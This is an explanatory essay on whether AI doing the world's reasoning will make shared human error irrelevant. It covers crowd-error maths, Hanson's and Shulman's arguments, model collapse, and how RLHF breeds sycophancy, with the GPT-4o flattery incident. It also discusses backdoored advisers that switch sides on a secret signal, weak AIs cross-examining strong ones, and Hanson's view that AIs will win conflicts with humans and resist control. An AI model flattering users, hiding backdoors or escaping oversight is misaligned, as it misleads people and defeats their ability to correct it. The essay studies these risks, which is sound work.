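# Whether AI will take over the work of understanding the world, and what that means for shared human error

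## The question and the terms it needs

People often share false beliefs. A profession, a country or most of the people alive can be wrong about the same thing, and asking more people does not help, because the next person is likely to make the same mistake. A collective error is a false belief that many reasoners share, so averaging their opinions or taking a vote does not remove it. Computer programs now do a growing share of the world's reasoning. If they come to do most of it, will the mistakes that people share still matter?

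Biologists' miscount of human chromosomes is a good example of a collective error. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter, working from slices of testicular tissue, put the number at 48. Other researchers also counted 48 on their own slides, and textbooks gave that figure for three decades. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, who had better ways of spreading the chromosomes apart, reported the correct number, 46. They added that some colleagues had recently paused a study of liver cells because they kept counting 46 chromosomes instead of the expected 48. A poll of experts in 1950 would have given the wrong number, and polling ten times as many would not have helped. The error did little harm, though, and anyone could check it by counting again. Errors about war, disease or the economy are seldom as harmless or as easy to check.

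Some writers expect such errors to stop shaping events. In *This is the Dream Time*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson imagined distant descendants who would remember the present as a brief era when delusions drove history. Today, people who expect this change usually point to AI, especially large language models and the agents built from them.

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers run an enormous body of writing through a network of adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and gradually change the numbers so that the program gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Further training turns it into something that answers questions and follows instructions. It writes a reply one piece at a time, adding each piece to the text before producing the next. An AI agent is a system that runs such a model in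 a loop. Someone gives it a goal, and the model picks a step, such as searching the web, running some code or sending a message. The result comes back as new input, and the model picks another step, until the task is finished or someone stops it. If someone asks why a factory's sales fell, a language model on its own writes a paragraph, while an agent may search the accounts for hours first.

Whether either system believes anything in the sense that a person does is a question for the philosophy of mind, but the effects on the world do not depend on the answer. When an AI system produces a claim and people or other systems act on it, the claim works for practical purposes as a machine-generated belief.

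The handover is the process by which AI systems take over from people the work of finding things out, checking them and deciding what to believe. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, predicts that AI will eventually automate "epistemic labor", which covers both producing knowledge and communicating it. The handover can be partial. A weather service may leave the forecast to a program while its staff decide whether to issue a warning, and a reader may ask an AI assistant to check something that a human journalist found out.

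### What the answer "no" requires

Human collective error would stop mattering only if four things were true together:

1. Machines are more accurate than people on the questions that matter.
2. Decisions follow what the machines believe.
3. The machines' own errors are neither inherited from people nor worse than people's.
4. Nothing irreversible happens first.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Accuracy, for example, may depend on whether a question is checkable, meaning that anyone can easily test the answer without relying on somebody's opinion. Whether a piece of software runs or crashes is checkable, but whether a war will stay small, or a new institution will still be working in fifty years, is not checkable until it is too late for the answer to be useful. A machine could do very well on checkable questions and no better than people on the others.

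Accurate machines would also change little if nobody acted on their conclusions. A minister may have an excellent forecast and still follow the mood of the voters. Forethought attributes today's bad beliefs partly to political and self-serving incentives, which better information alone will not remove.

The condition about the machines' own errors can fail in two ways. If machines learn their mistakes from people, human error persists through the machines. If they make more serious mistakes of their own, human error may have stopped mattering, but only because something more damaging has replaced it, which is not the outcome the optimists have in mind.

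Machines with excellent judgement could arrive too late, even if everyone listens to them. If they arrive in twenty years, a war or a badly designed constitution in the nineteenth year may already have closed off the futures that good judgement would have chosen. Hanson himself allows in his essay that present delusions may influence a few choices that permanently change the options of later generations.

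The conditions are also matters of degree. If machines outdo people on most important questions and governments listen to them about half the time, human error matters less than before. How much less depends on which questions those are and which governments listen.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Why should a belief that thousands of people share be less reliable than one that thousands of people reached separately? The usual starting point is a competition at a livestock show in the west of England, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh as a dressed carcass. The statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of their entries in 1907. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and corrected some slips in the published figures. There were 787 usable guesses, with a standard deviation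 (the usual measure of spread) of about 62 lb. Their mean was 1,197 lb, the same as the ox's dressed weight.

Some visitors guessed too high and others too low, for largely unrelated reasons, so these random errors cancelled in the average. Shared bias is the part of many people's errors that points the same way, and it does not cancel. For instance, people tend to underestimate large quantities, and if a thousand people all guess low, their average will be low too. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers tried to counteract this tendency in *Crowd control* (2021).

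A short formula covers both cases. Let n judges estimate some quantity. Each judge's error has a fixed part b, the shared bias, and a variable part with standard deviation s. Let r be the error correlation between any two judges, which measures how far they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Then

expected squared error of the average = b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The b² appears because averaging identical offsets returns the same offset. The second term is the variance of the average. The variance of the sum of n variable errors consists of n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each, one for every ordered pair of judges. Dividing that total by n² gives the second term. As n grows, (1 − r)/n approaches zero, while b² and rs² do not change.

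Now take 100 judges with no shared bias (b = 0) and individual errors of typical size 10 (s = 10). If their errors are independent, r = 0, the expected squared error is 100 × 1/100 = 1, and the typical error of the average, its square root, is 1. The group is ten times as accurate as one member. If r = 0.5, the expected squared error is 100 × (0.5 + 0.005) = 50.5 and the typical error is about 7.1. Other group sizes, with the same b and s, give these typical errors:

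| Error correlation r | 1 judge | 10 judges | 100 judges | No limit on judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

When the correlation between judges is 0.5, adding more than ten judges adds little to what a crowd can contribute. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed this loss by converting a set of dependent sources into a smaller, equivalent number of independent ones. By this measure, 100 judges with r = 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent judges. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same relationship to calculate how many correlated judgements would match a given number of independent ones. With r = 0.1, matching five independent judges takes nine correlated judges and matching nine takes 81, but no number can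 match ten.

The two terms that do not cancel, b² and rs², describe different kinds of error. A constant bias, such as a tendency to underestimate, is b, and anyone who knows about it can correct for it. Where people tend to guess low, for example, one can pick a value somewhat above the median estimate, as Dietrich and List (2026) mention in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. Correlated error, which rs² describes, changes direction from question to question. The judges may all have read the same misleading report on one question and a different one on the next, so there is no constant bias to subtract. On any single question, however, an outsider cannot tell the two kinds of error apart.

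The scatter among a group's estimates reflects only the errors its members do not share, so agreement does not reveal how large the shared errors are. With s = 10 and r = 0.9, the group looks precise because its estimates typically lie within about 3 of their own average, but that average is about 9.5 from the truth. The same reasoning applies to any set of judges, whether people or programs, and researchers have also measured r for language models.

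Averaging still helps. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) uses a more general version of the formula, in which judges can differ in skill and be weighted differently. It shows that a weighted average almost always beats relying on the single best member, even when the members are biased, unless one can identify that member with certainty. It also shows that the most valuable person to add to a group is someone whose errors run opposite to everyone else's, so a less skilled judge can add more than a better one who thinks like the rest. But the paper's standard is whether the crowd outperforms an individual, and a crowd can meet it and still be far from the truth.

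Votes behave much like averages. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet considered a yes/no question on which each voter is right with the same probability, greater than one half, and independently of the others. As more voters join, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty. If 101 voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

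Dietrich and List extended this result to questions with many possible answers, using the median in place of the majority, and then dropped the assumptions they call "very unrealistic". Real judges talk to each other and share evidence, and the evidence is sometimes misleading. If people are merely more likely to be in a favourable situation than in an equally unfavourable one, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability typically levels off below certainty. Suppose that on nine questions in ten the evidence gives each voter a 60 per cent chance of being right, and that on the tenth it misleads and the chance falls to 40. A very large electorate will almost always get the nine right and the tenth wrong, so its reliability levels off at about 90 per cent, and adding voters makes the error on the tenth more likely. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*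 (2026) describes an extreme case from earlier work, in which one highly influential source limits a group's accuracy however many people join.

### True belief, knowledge and understanding

So far accuracy has meant only how close an answer comes to the truth, but philosophers also distinguish true belief from knowledge and understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a house that burned down because of faulty wiring. A neighbour who guesses that the wiring was to blame has a true belief. A neighbour who heard it from the fire investigator knows it, because the investigator is a reliable source. The investigator also understands why the house burned down, and can explain how the fault started the fire, answer someone who suspects a cigarette, and say which other houses on the street are at risk.

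Understanding something means knowing that it is so and also being able to explain why, challenge it and use it in new cases. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of one they have never seen because they can work out how a change in one part will affect the others. Feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. Many people are confident that they know how a helicopter achieves lift until someone asks them to explain it.

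People can easily pass knowledge to one another. If you tell a stranger that the next train arrives at 4:15, the stranger now knows it too, by deference, which means adopting a belief because of who holds it, without following the reasons. Whether understanding can be passed on this way is disputed. The classicist Myles Burnyeat thought it could not, at least not in the same sense, since a teacher may explain Type II diabetes perfectly well to a class that still does not understand it. The philosopher Stephen Grimm offers a counterexample in which someone asks why you are late, you say "traffic", and they understand. Both seem right about their own cases. One word is enough for a listener who already knows about roads and rush hours, but the class has no such background.

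The difference matters when people get their answers from machines. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) ask readers to imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They think people should use its answers, but that three things would still be missing: the ability to explain a claim, the ability to challenge and if necessary reject it, and the skill to carry on if the oracle went away. No one person needs all three, as long as the community has them collectively and passes them on.

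People have long relied on some knowledge that they do not understand. As Heidari and Mohseni point out, doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works. They could do so safely largely because they could check the results. A surgeon could see whether the patient was asleep, and whether the patient woke up afterwards, without a theory of anaesthesia.

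## Why some expect human error to stop mattering

Hanson expects delusions to stop driving history because people who act on harmful false beliefs do worse than others, and their rivals eventually replace them. This check is similar to the one that let surgeons rely on an anaesthetic nobody fully understood, but surgeons could tell much sooner if something was wrong. Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, expects collective errors to fade because he thinks AI advisers could become so reliable and widely trusted that politicians and officials would face consequences for ignoring them.

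### Hanson's argument from selection

Hanson's 2009 essay on the blog Overcoming Bias takes its title from "dreamtime", an English name for the creation stories of Aboriginal Australians. He compares the distant past, the present and the distant future.

Our distant ancestors were hunters who lived in small, scattered groups, with barely enough to support themselves and their children. They held many false beliefs, such as mistaken ideas about the stars, but these rarely made them much worse off, because their behaviour had a very long time to adapt to surroundings that changed slowly.

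Hanson gives several reasons why false beliefs do more damage now. Knowledge has grown so fast and overturned so much that hardly any idea seems too absurd to be possible. Wealth lets people act on crazy beliefs for decades and still live comfortably. People also hold beliefs partly to impress others, which economists call signalling. Hanson thinks families pay for medical care partly to show that they care, and people take up politics partly to display their character and loyalty. Such habits did little harm in the small groups where they evolved, but they are badly suited to a fast-changing world.

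Abstract reasoning makes matters worse. Hanson thinks the mind has a "near" mode for nearby, practical matters and a "far" mode for distant, abstract ones, and that the far mode evolved more to make a good impression than to be right. Pensions, climate policy and foreign wars all call for the far mode. Professionals far more skilled than any ancestral storyteller now produce the arguments and stories that people hear, and they have good reason to say what their audiences or patrons want to hear.

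Hanson expects all this to end. Our descendants will probably spread across space and split into many separate societies. If they can have as many children as they like, their numbers will eventually catch up with their wealth. Income per person cannot keep rising forever, because even one doubling per century would multiply it over a million years by a number with about 3,000 zeros, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms to make things from. People in rich countries now have few children, but groups such as the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, grow much faster. If one person in a thousand belongs to a group that doubles every 25 years, and everyone else's numbers stay level, the group will outnumber everyone else after 250 years.

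Near subsistence, people have no spare wealth to absorb their mistakes. A community that spends a tenth of its income on useless medicine will raise fewer children than a neighbour that does not. Hanson also expects that by then discovery will have almost stopped and many people will know most of what is worth knowing. Competition and accumulated knowledge together would restore what he calls "a clear-headed relation between behavior and reality". He expects these poorer descendants to be basically happy.

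This argument does not require AI, but it does require that people stay free to have children and live as they choose, and that no central authority becomes strong enough to stop them. A commenter on the essay doubted both conditions, arguing that whoever is in charge has the most reason to restrict births where they cause problems, so fertility may stay free mainly among creatures with little wish to reproduce. Hanson had allowed for "strong central controls" as an exception, but it is a large one. A government that controlled births everywhere would have no competitors, so its mistakes could not be selected against. Still, Hanson's argument does not need freedom everywhere. One unrestrained, expanding society could be enough, provided that the others cannot hold it back.

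Even if every premise holds, selection may need centuries or much longer to do its work, and an irreversible mistake could come first.

### Whether selection rewards true beliefs

Selection favours beliefs that help their holders survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs are true. Hanson's hunters, for example, were well adapted in their behaviour but held many false beliefs.

Suppose a rustle in the grass comes from a predator one time in a hundred. Running away uses one unit of energy, while staying put when there is a predator loses the equivalent of 500. An animal that always runs loses one unit per rustle, and one that never runs loses five on average. The animal that takes every rustle for a predator is wrong 99 times in 100, yet it does better than one that correctly thinks each rustle is probably harmless and stays put. An animal that knew the true odds and ran anyway would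 do just as well, so selection in this case neither requires the false belief nor removes it.

Researchers disagree about how often false beliefs are useful in themselves. In *The evolution of misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett rejected many proposed examples but accepted positive illusions, which are flattering beliefs about one's abilities and prospects. Wilson and Lynn (2010) found the case for positive illusions weak, but thought useful belief systems depend heavily on other false beliefs. In their view, evolution leads people towards accurate beliefs only as far as accuracy helps them reproduce.

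*You can't always get what you want* (2010), another commentary on the same paper, lists further ways for false beliefs to survive. Many may make no difference to reproduction, and some harmful ones may escape selection anyway. A useful belief may also vary reliably with the facts without being true. For example, villagers might avoid a swamp because they think an angry spirit lives there. They would catch less malaria than their neighbours, and their fear would rise and fall with the real danger, even though there is no spirit.

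Hanson's premise about discovery fills part of this gap. If many people know most of what is worth knowing, the villagers can learn about mosquitoes. They may still believe in the spirit, though, if that belief holds the village together. In October 2026, Hanson wrote in *Overcoming Bias* that individuals often have good reasons to indulge in delusions about religion, astrology or their own destiny.

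A more serious difficulty is that selection works against beliefs that harm the people who hold them, but not necessarily against beliefs that harm others. A false belief that makes a group fight harder, and so take its neighbours' land, may spread because its falsehood helps the group. Competition could adapt people's behaviour to their own success and still leave many errors that are disastrous for everyone else.

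### Hanson on culture and AI descendants

Hanson now worries less about particular delusions than about what he calls cultural drift. In a 2025 interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations*, he said that cultures improve through natural selection, which needs many different cultures, real penalties for failure and enough stability within each culture to show whether its habits work. By his account, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures in the eighteenth century, and war and famine tested them hard. Today it has something close to a single culture, in which people are rich and comfortable and admire those who change it. He thinks its values therefore drift, and he takes falling birth rates as the clearest sign that the drift is harmful.

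He also no longer expects a single move from the dreamtime to a clear-headed future. He told The Generalist that our civilisation will probably fall and others may rise after it, perhaps half a dozen in all. If so, eras in which delusions have serious consequences could return.

In this argument, AI brings selection back sooner. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson calls AIs our literal descendants, who will inherit many of our features, change their values as descendants always have, and win conflicts with their human ancestors. Companies can copy an AI far faster than parents can raise a child. Once AIs can do nearly all human work, he expects wages to fall to what it costs to run an AI, which is well below what a person needs to live on. A population of AIs earning only that much would have nothing left over to absorb its mistakes.

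It is less clear whether this would end cultural drift, as Hanson acknowledges in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*. He considers both AIs and emulations, which would be computer simulations of particular human brains. Selection among them would probably be fierce if regulators allowed it. But they would take their first norms from human culture, and he sees no reason why those norms should drift more slowly in machines. He also fears that people will strictly control AIs out of worry that they will have harmful goals. Controlled AIs could not form their own cultures, and drift would continue for both people and machines. He considers this a neglected downside of work on AI safety.

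Hanson is somewhat more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, because people who resist market competition in their own lives seem willing to let it govern AIs. He thinks this could fail if people love AIs so much that they shield them from competition, or fear them so much that they tie AIs to human values.

A reader of that post objected that Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean several things. A culture can spread without helping its members to have children, and an AI can spread because it earns money for its owner. Market selection among AIs would therefore reward true beliefs in some industries and pleasing ones in others. A program that predicts harvests earns money by being right, but one that keeps lonely people company may earn more by agreeing with them.

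Even if selection worked as Hanson hopes, human error would stop mattering largely because people would no longer have much power to act on their errors, rather than because AI had helped them make better decisions.

### Shulman's argument from trusted advice

Shulman describes a future in which people still make the decisions but have much better advice. He made the argument in a 2024 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

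Shulman points out that journalists, scientists, officials and voters all do cognitive work, which is what AI changes most. He thinks a very advanced society would be as capable of excellent forecasts and an excellent shared understanding of its own affairs, within the limits of what is possible, as it would be of having the germ theory of disease. He is less sure that every society would want such forecasts and understanding, and he worries that some will suppress findings that make them uncomfortable.

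He expects the greatest change on questions that people now treat as matters of opinion. In engineering, bad ideas eventually fail visibly. But suppose the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a new tax would cost jobs. Opponents of the tax talk as if the loss were certain and supporters as if it were impossible, so the minister hears two wrong answers. An adviser who reliably said "70 per cent" would not settle the question, but would let the minister weigh the risk properly.

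Much depends on whether opposing sides can trust the same answer. Shulman imagines conservative and progressive computer scientists who each train an AI to predict events accurately. They then use interpretability, techniques for examining a model's internal workings, to find out what it treats as true. If the AIs agree, someone with no technical knowledge has good reason to take their answer seriously, just as people have good reason to accept the age of the dinosaurs because geologists of every religion agree on it. Agreement between the AIs is weaker evidence if they could share a bias, for instance because they learned from the same writings.

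For questions without a clear answer to check against, Shulman proposes testing the methods of reasoning instead. Researchers could find out which rules of reasoning lead AIs to correct answers on questions whose answers they know, try to train an AI to deceive people while obeying those rules, and keep the rules that prevent the deception. As a precedent, some scientific journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone has seen the results. These studies hold up about as often as they should when others repeat them, whereas he says only about half of studies in prestigious journals do. It is harder to establish whether rules that work on checkable questions also work on ethics or long-term strategy.

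### How advisers might have changed the COVID-19 pandemic

Shulman tests his argument on the COVID-19 pandemic, following it from the years before the outbreak to the disputes over vaccination.

Shulman begins with prevention. Experts already knew that pandemics recur and that coronaviruses were a likely source. He puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. If the yearly chance of such a pandemic were, say, 2 per cent, the expected loss would be $200 billion a year, and a programme that halved the chance would be worth $100 billion annually. Shulman thinks spending on that scale would have paid for worldwide monitoring, which might have identified the virus as soon as the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan. Governments had most of the information they needed here but lacked a reason to act on it before the disaster.

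Shulman suggests that some local officials in Wuhan may have held back bad news to avoid a panic that could damage their careers. An AI working for the national leadership could have pieced together what was happening from scattered reports and forecast the harm to the country and the ruling party. Another could have advised the local officials. If everyone trusted its advice, an official who followed it would be safe from blame, and hiding the outbreak would be riskier than reporting it. With earlier warning, governments could have stopped flights in time and checked whether their contact tracing was good enough to contain the disease.

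The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed its own test, which was faulty and late, and meanwhile kept others from testing. Shulman thinks a trusted adviser could have pushed the president to overrule the agency by showing him how the delay would harm the country and his chances of re-election.

He gives credit to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid manufacturers to produce vaccines before trials had shown that they worked, but thinks it should have spent at least ten times as much. European governments haggled over prices and, by his estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He attributes this caution to fear of blame, because a politician who buys a vaccine that fails looks foolish, while one who waits is doing what most others do. If the public could see that the best available forecast favoured buying, waiting would look foolish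 instead. An adviser could also have helped a president who wanted a vaccine before an election speed up challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to learn quickly whether a vaccine works.

The last step in the argument is public trust. After a change of president, many American conservatives became suspicious of the vaccines. Shulman imagines that an AI made by conservatives would tell them, as its rivals would, that the vaccines worked, and would add that refusing them was killing a disproportionate number of conservative voters.

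The example shows how advice can change incentives, but Shulman has the benefit of knowing which warnings turned out to be right. An honest adviser in January 2020 would have given a probability, because many outbreaks that look dangerous fade away. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. An adviser who said "30 per cent" that year might have been accurate and still have lost the public's trust. Showing that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time would take many forecasts on many subjects, and few people would follow the record closely enough to see it.

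### Objections to Shulman's argument

Wiblin, speaking for an imagined sceptic, objected to Shulman that an AI adviser, however clever, could not know some social facts without an experiment that it cannot run. Shulman replied that some people already forecast better than others, which could not happen if there were nothing to know. For example, the people who understood vaccines best were more likely to think that researchers could develop one much faster than ever before. Medicine and economics have also advanced over the past two centuries, and AI would put vastly more effort into such questions.

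This shows there is room for improvement, but not how much. Later in the interview, Shulman acknowledged that an AI cannot practise on recessions as it can on millions of games of Go, because the world has only one economic history. He expects AI to do much better than today's economists, but to learn far less than it could from billions of planets with different economies.

Wiblin also doubted that people would trust the advice, since many hold wild beliefs despite excellent evidence against them. Shulman answered that the public need not be convinced at first. National leaders can have their allies build or inspect an AI, and many would welcome its advice because they need accurate information to stay in power. They can use the advice to make better decisions without going as far as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, under which people would adopt a superintelligence's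 opinions wherever feasible. But helping leaders stay in power helps the country only where they must govern well to do so, and Shulman recognises that some regimes may prefer an AI that strengthens loyalty.

The sharpest objection was that politics is a contest for power. Before the 2020 election, President Trump wanted a vaccine quickly and his opponents had less reason to, so they might have asked their own advisers how to slow it down. Shulman replied that most people would find such sabotage appalling, and that it works only when voters blame the wrong party. If voters could ask an AI which party was responsible for a failure, and which would leave them better off in four years, sabotage would lose votes. He thinks as few as 5 per cent of voters could have an enormous effect if they took the answers seriously, and they would be enough to decide a close election.

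This reply works only if those voters trust the AI, so the earlier point that convincing leaders is enough does not apply here. Persuading leaders might bring better vaccines and forecasts, but changing what politicians gain from misleading people also requires that ordinary voters can tell an honest adviser from a dishonest one. Forethought treats this as a separate task from making AI more capable, and points out that people may trust AI findings too much as well as too little.

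Shulman thinks verification will be fairly easy once the technology is mature, because each party can then train its own adviser. It is harder earlier, when one company or country is far ahead and does not want to hand its best system to rivals. The system might also contain a backdoor, a hidden weakness that makes it change sides when it receives a secret signal. Shulman's partial solution is to have a weaker AI that one side trusts cross-examine a stronger one that it does not. Following an argument is often easier than finding it, so the weaker AI might catch the stronger one in a lie. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) gives another reason to work on such methods early. As AI takes over more research, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong truth-finding tools quickly, and building them will eventually stop being the hard part.

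Hanson's AI descendants and Shulman's AI advisers would do much of the world's reasoning, so both arguments depend on how well machines reason. Another 2026 article by Forethought, about how AI could help or harm people's efforts to work out what is true, concentrates on a world in which human reasoning still matters. Forethought expects outcomes to depend increasingly on how well AI systems form beliefs. It warns that the influences on their reasoning could be enormously important and quite unlike those on ours, but the article does not cover them.

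## How a machine comes to hold a belief, and where human error enters

An AI system draws what it states as fact from its training and from what it reads while it works. Developers train a language model to predict human writing, to give answers that people approve of, and to give answers that pass an automatic check. Once the model is in use, it can also search for documents before it replies. Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, a blog essay on the side effects of training, points out that companies mix and repeat these kinds of training, so it can be hard to tell which one produced a particular habit. Human error can enter in a different way at each of these points, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

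### Learning to predict human text

*Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes how a language model is trained by repeatedly predicting the missing last word of a passage. The model does well when it matches the writer's word, whether or not the writer was right. A model trained in 1955 on every biology textbook then in print would have answered 48 when asked how many chromosomes people have. A larger model trained for longer on the same books would have given the same wrong answer.

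The way training penalises a wrong guess makes this exact. Say a share p of the texts give the number as 48 and the rest give 46. If the model assigns 48 a probability of q, its average penalty is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = p. A perfect predictor that had met nine texts saying 48 for every one saying 46 would put the chance of 48 at 90 per cent. That figure measures how often people write something, which may be far from how likely it is to be true.

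Some errors in a model's training text don't show up in its answers. If writers misremember a date in many different ways, the correct date is probably still the most common, and the model will usually give it. A model also learns differences between kinds of writer, so a question phrased the way a doctor would phrase it tends to get the sort of answer a doctor would give. The errors that remain are the ones nearly all the available writers share.

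Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a model learns how language behaves but forms no beliefs about the world. On their view, the same process produces both true statements and invented facts. The penalty above contains no term for truth, but the world shapes what people write, and predicting their writing sometimes requires getting the world right. For example, the most reliable way to predict the answers to millions of unfamiliar multiplications is to multiply. Later training can also reward correct answers.

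Developers can reduce inherited error by giving more weight to reliable texts or by adding newer ones. Both remedies work only if someone has already noticed the mistake. A careful developer in 1955 would have given more weight to the textbooks, and so to any errors in them that nobody had noticed yet.

### When models learn from text that models wrote

Demand for training text has outgrown the supply of human writing, so developers also train models on text that other models produced. In 2024 researchers reported that doing this carelessly could ruin a model, an effect known as model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their findings that rare events disappeared from the models' output, the models' behaviour narrowed, and the defects were irreversible.

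Rare facts can disappear when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions some unusual fact, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 new documents, the chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 per cent. If that happens and the next model trains only on those documents, it cannot learn the fact or pass it on. Each generation runs the same risk again. This matters for collective error because a correction usually starts out as a rare claim, as the count of 46 human chromosomes did in 1956.

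*Context Collapse* also reports a theoretical result that looks much worse, in which as little as 0.1 per cent of machine-written data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) points out that this analysis covers a single round of training on data partly from a flawed source, rather than many generations of models.

Later work has made the danger look more avoidable, depending largely on whether machine-written text replaces human text or is added to it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on each other's output, but that keeping enough real data in every generation can hold it off. In the example above, the next model would still train on the original documents, which contain the unusual fact. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that while sufficiently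 well-behaved models avoid collapse when data accumulates, others can collapse badly even then.

*Position* (2025), which disputes the gloomier forecasts, notes that some people have proposed setting human text aside now, while the internet still has plenty of it, and that the leading AI companies have in effect already done so by collecting it.

Developers can also filter what the models write. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), a scoring program kept the better machine-written solutions to mathematical problems for the next round of training. Performance rose and then fell when each round used the same amount of data. When the amount increased from round to round, performance mostly kept rising, though some runs still declined after very long training. Filtering depends on accurate scores, which are fairly easy to produce for mathematics. On a question that nobody can check, the filter keeps answers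 that match what its designers or judges already believe.

### Training on human approval

A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions. To make it helpful, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

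Suppose that raters are wrong on 30 per cent of questions of a certain kind, and that they all prefer the same wrong answers. A model trained perfectly to please them always gives the answer they prefer, so it is right on 70 per cent of the questions. A model able to work out 95 per cent of the correct answers would end up no more accurate, because it would lose marks whenever it contradicted the raters, and further training would remove those answers. Its extra ability would only make it better at predicting what the raters like.

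The limit depends on the raters making the same mistakes. If they erred independently, the majority would almost always be right, as with Condorcet's voters, and a model that learned to match the majority's judgments could be far more accurate than any single rater.

People may like agreement too much. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell people what they already think or want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed, and studies how it changes as developers select harder for high scores. For example, suppose a model endorses a user's mistake in 20 per cent of its drafts, and the reward model always scores those drafts above honest ones. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of N drafts, the result is honest only when all N are, so the chance of flattery is 1 − 0.8^N. That is 20 per cent with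 one draft, 67 per cent with five and 89 per cent with ten. Real reward models favour flattery less strongly, but selection can magnify a slight preference in the same way.

OpenAI met the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained of excessive flattery. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI said afterwards that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to cause the flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in trials rated it well and the company released it. The usual measure, user approval, had not revealed the problem. OpenAI soon withdrew the update.

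### How much people reward flattery

Researchers disagree about whether raters' preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is built into this kind of training, which asks raters which of two answers is better. That question reduces a complicated judgement to one choice, and the reward model can easily learn from those choices to favour agreement with the user. On this view, more data of the same kind cannot solve the problem.

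In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference in three large collections of human choices. HH-RLHF comes from paid workers who played the part of users, Chatbot Arena from people who compared models and voted on a public website, and Community Alignment from raters in five countries. The researchers, most of them at Meta, checked an AI grader against human judgements, used it to score how far each answer agreed with the user, and compared the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected.

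| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People had only a modest preference for agreeable answers, often in cases where the user was right. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or personal relations, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

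These differences suggest that the right preference data might solve the problem, since the result seems to depend on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge. But human feedback may still contribute to it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model often rewarded for agreeing with correct users may learn to agree with users in general. They recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data to include enough cases where a good answer contradicts the user.

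AI judges now do some of the rating, and people's errors can reach the model through the instructions they write for the judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into marking schemes. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained some copies of a small model under 20 such schemes and others under schemes that favoured the opposite values. The first group wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time, and the second 36.9 per cent. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Values picked at random moved the results in both directions.

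A developer's interests can enter the same way. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on AI advisers, warns that companies have a reason to train away any concerns their models express about AI development. Better raters would not correct this bias, because it would come from the company's choice of what to reward.

### Training against answers that a program can check

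For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a program. If the task is to write code that sorts a list of numbers, the program can run the code on a thousand lists and check that each comes back in order. Even if raters would misjudge 30 per cent of such code by reading it, their errors no longer limit the model, because their opinions are not part of the score. A more able model now scores higher by being right more often. The same method works for mathematical problems with known answers and for proofs that a computer can check line by line. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

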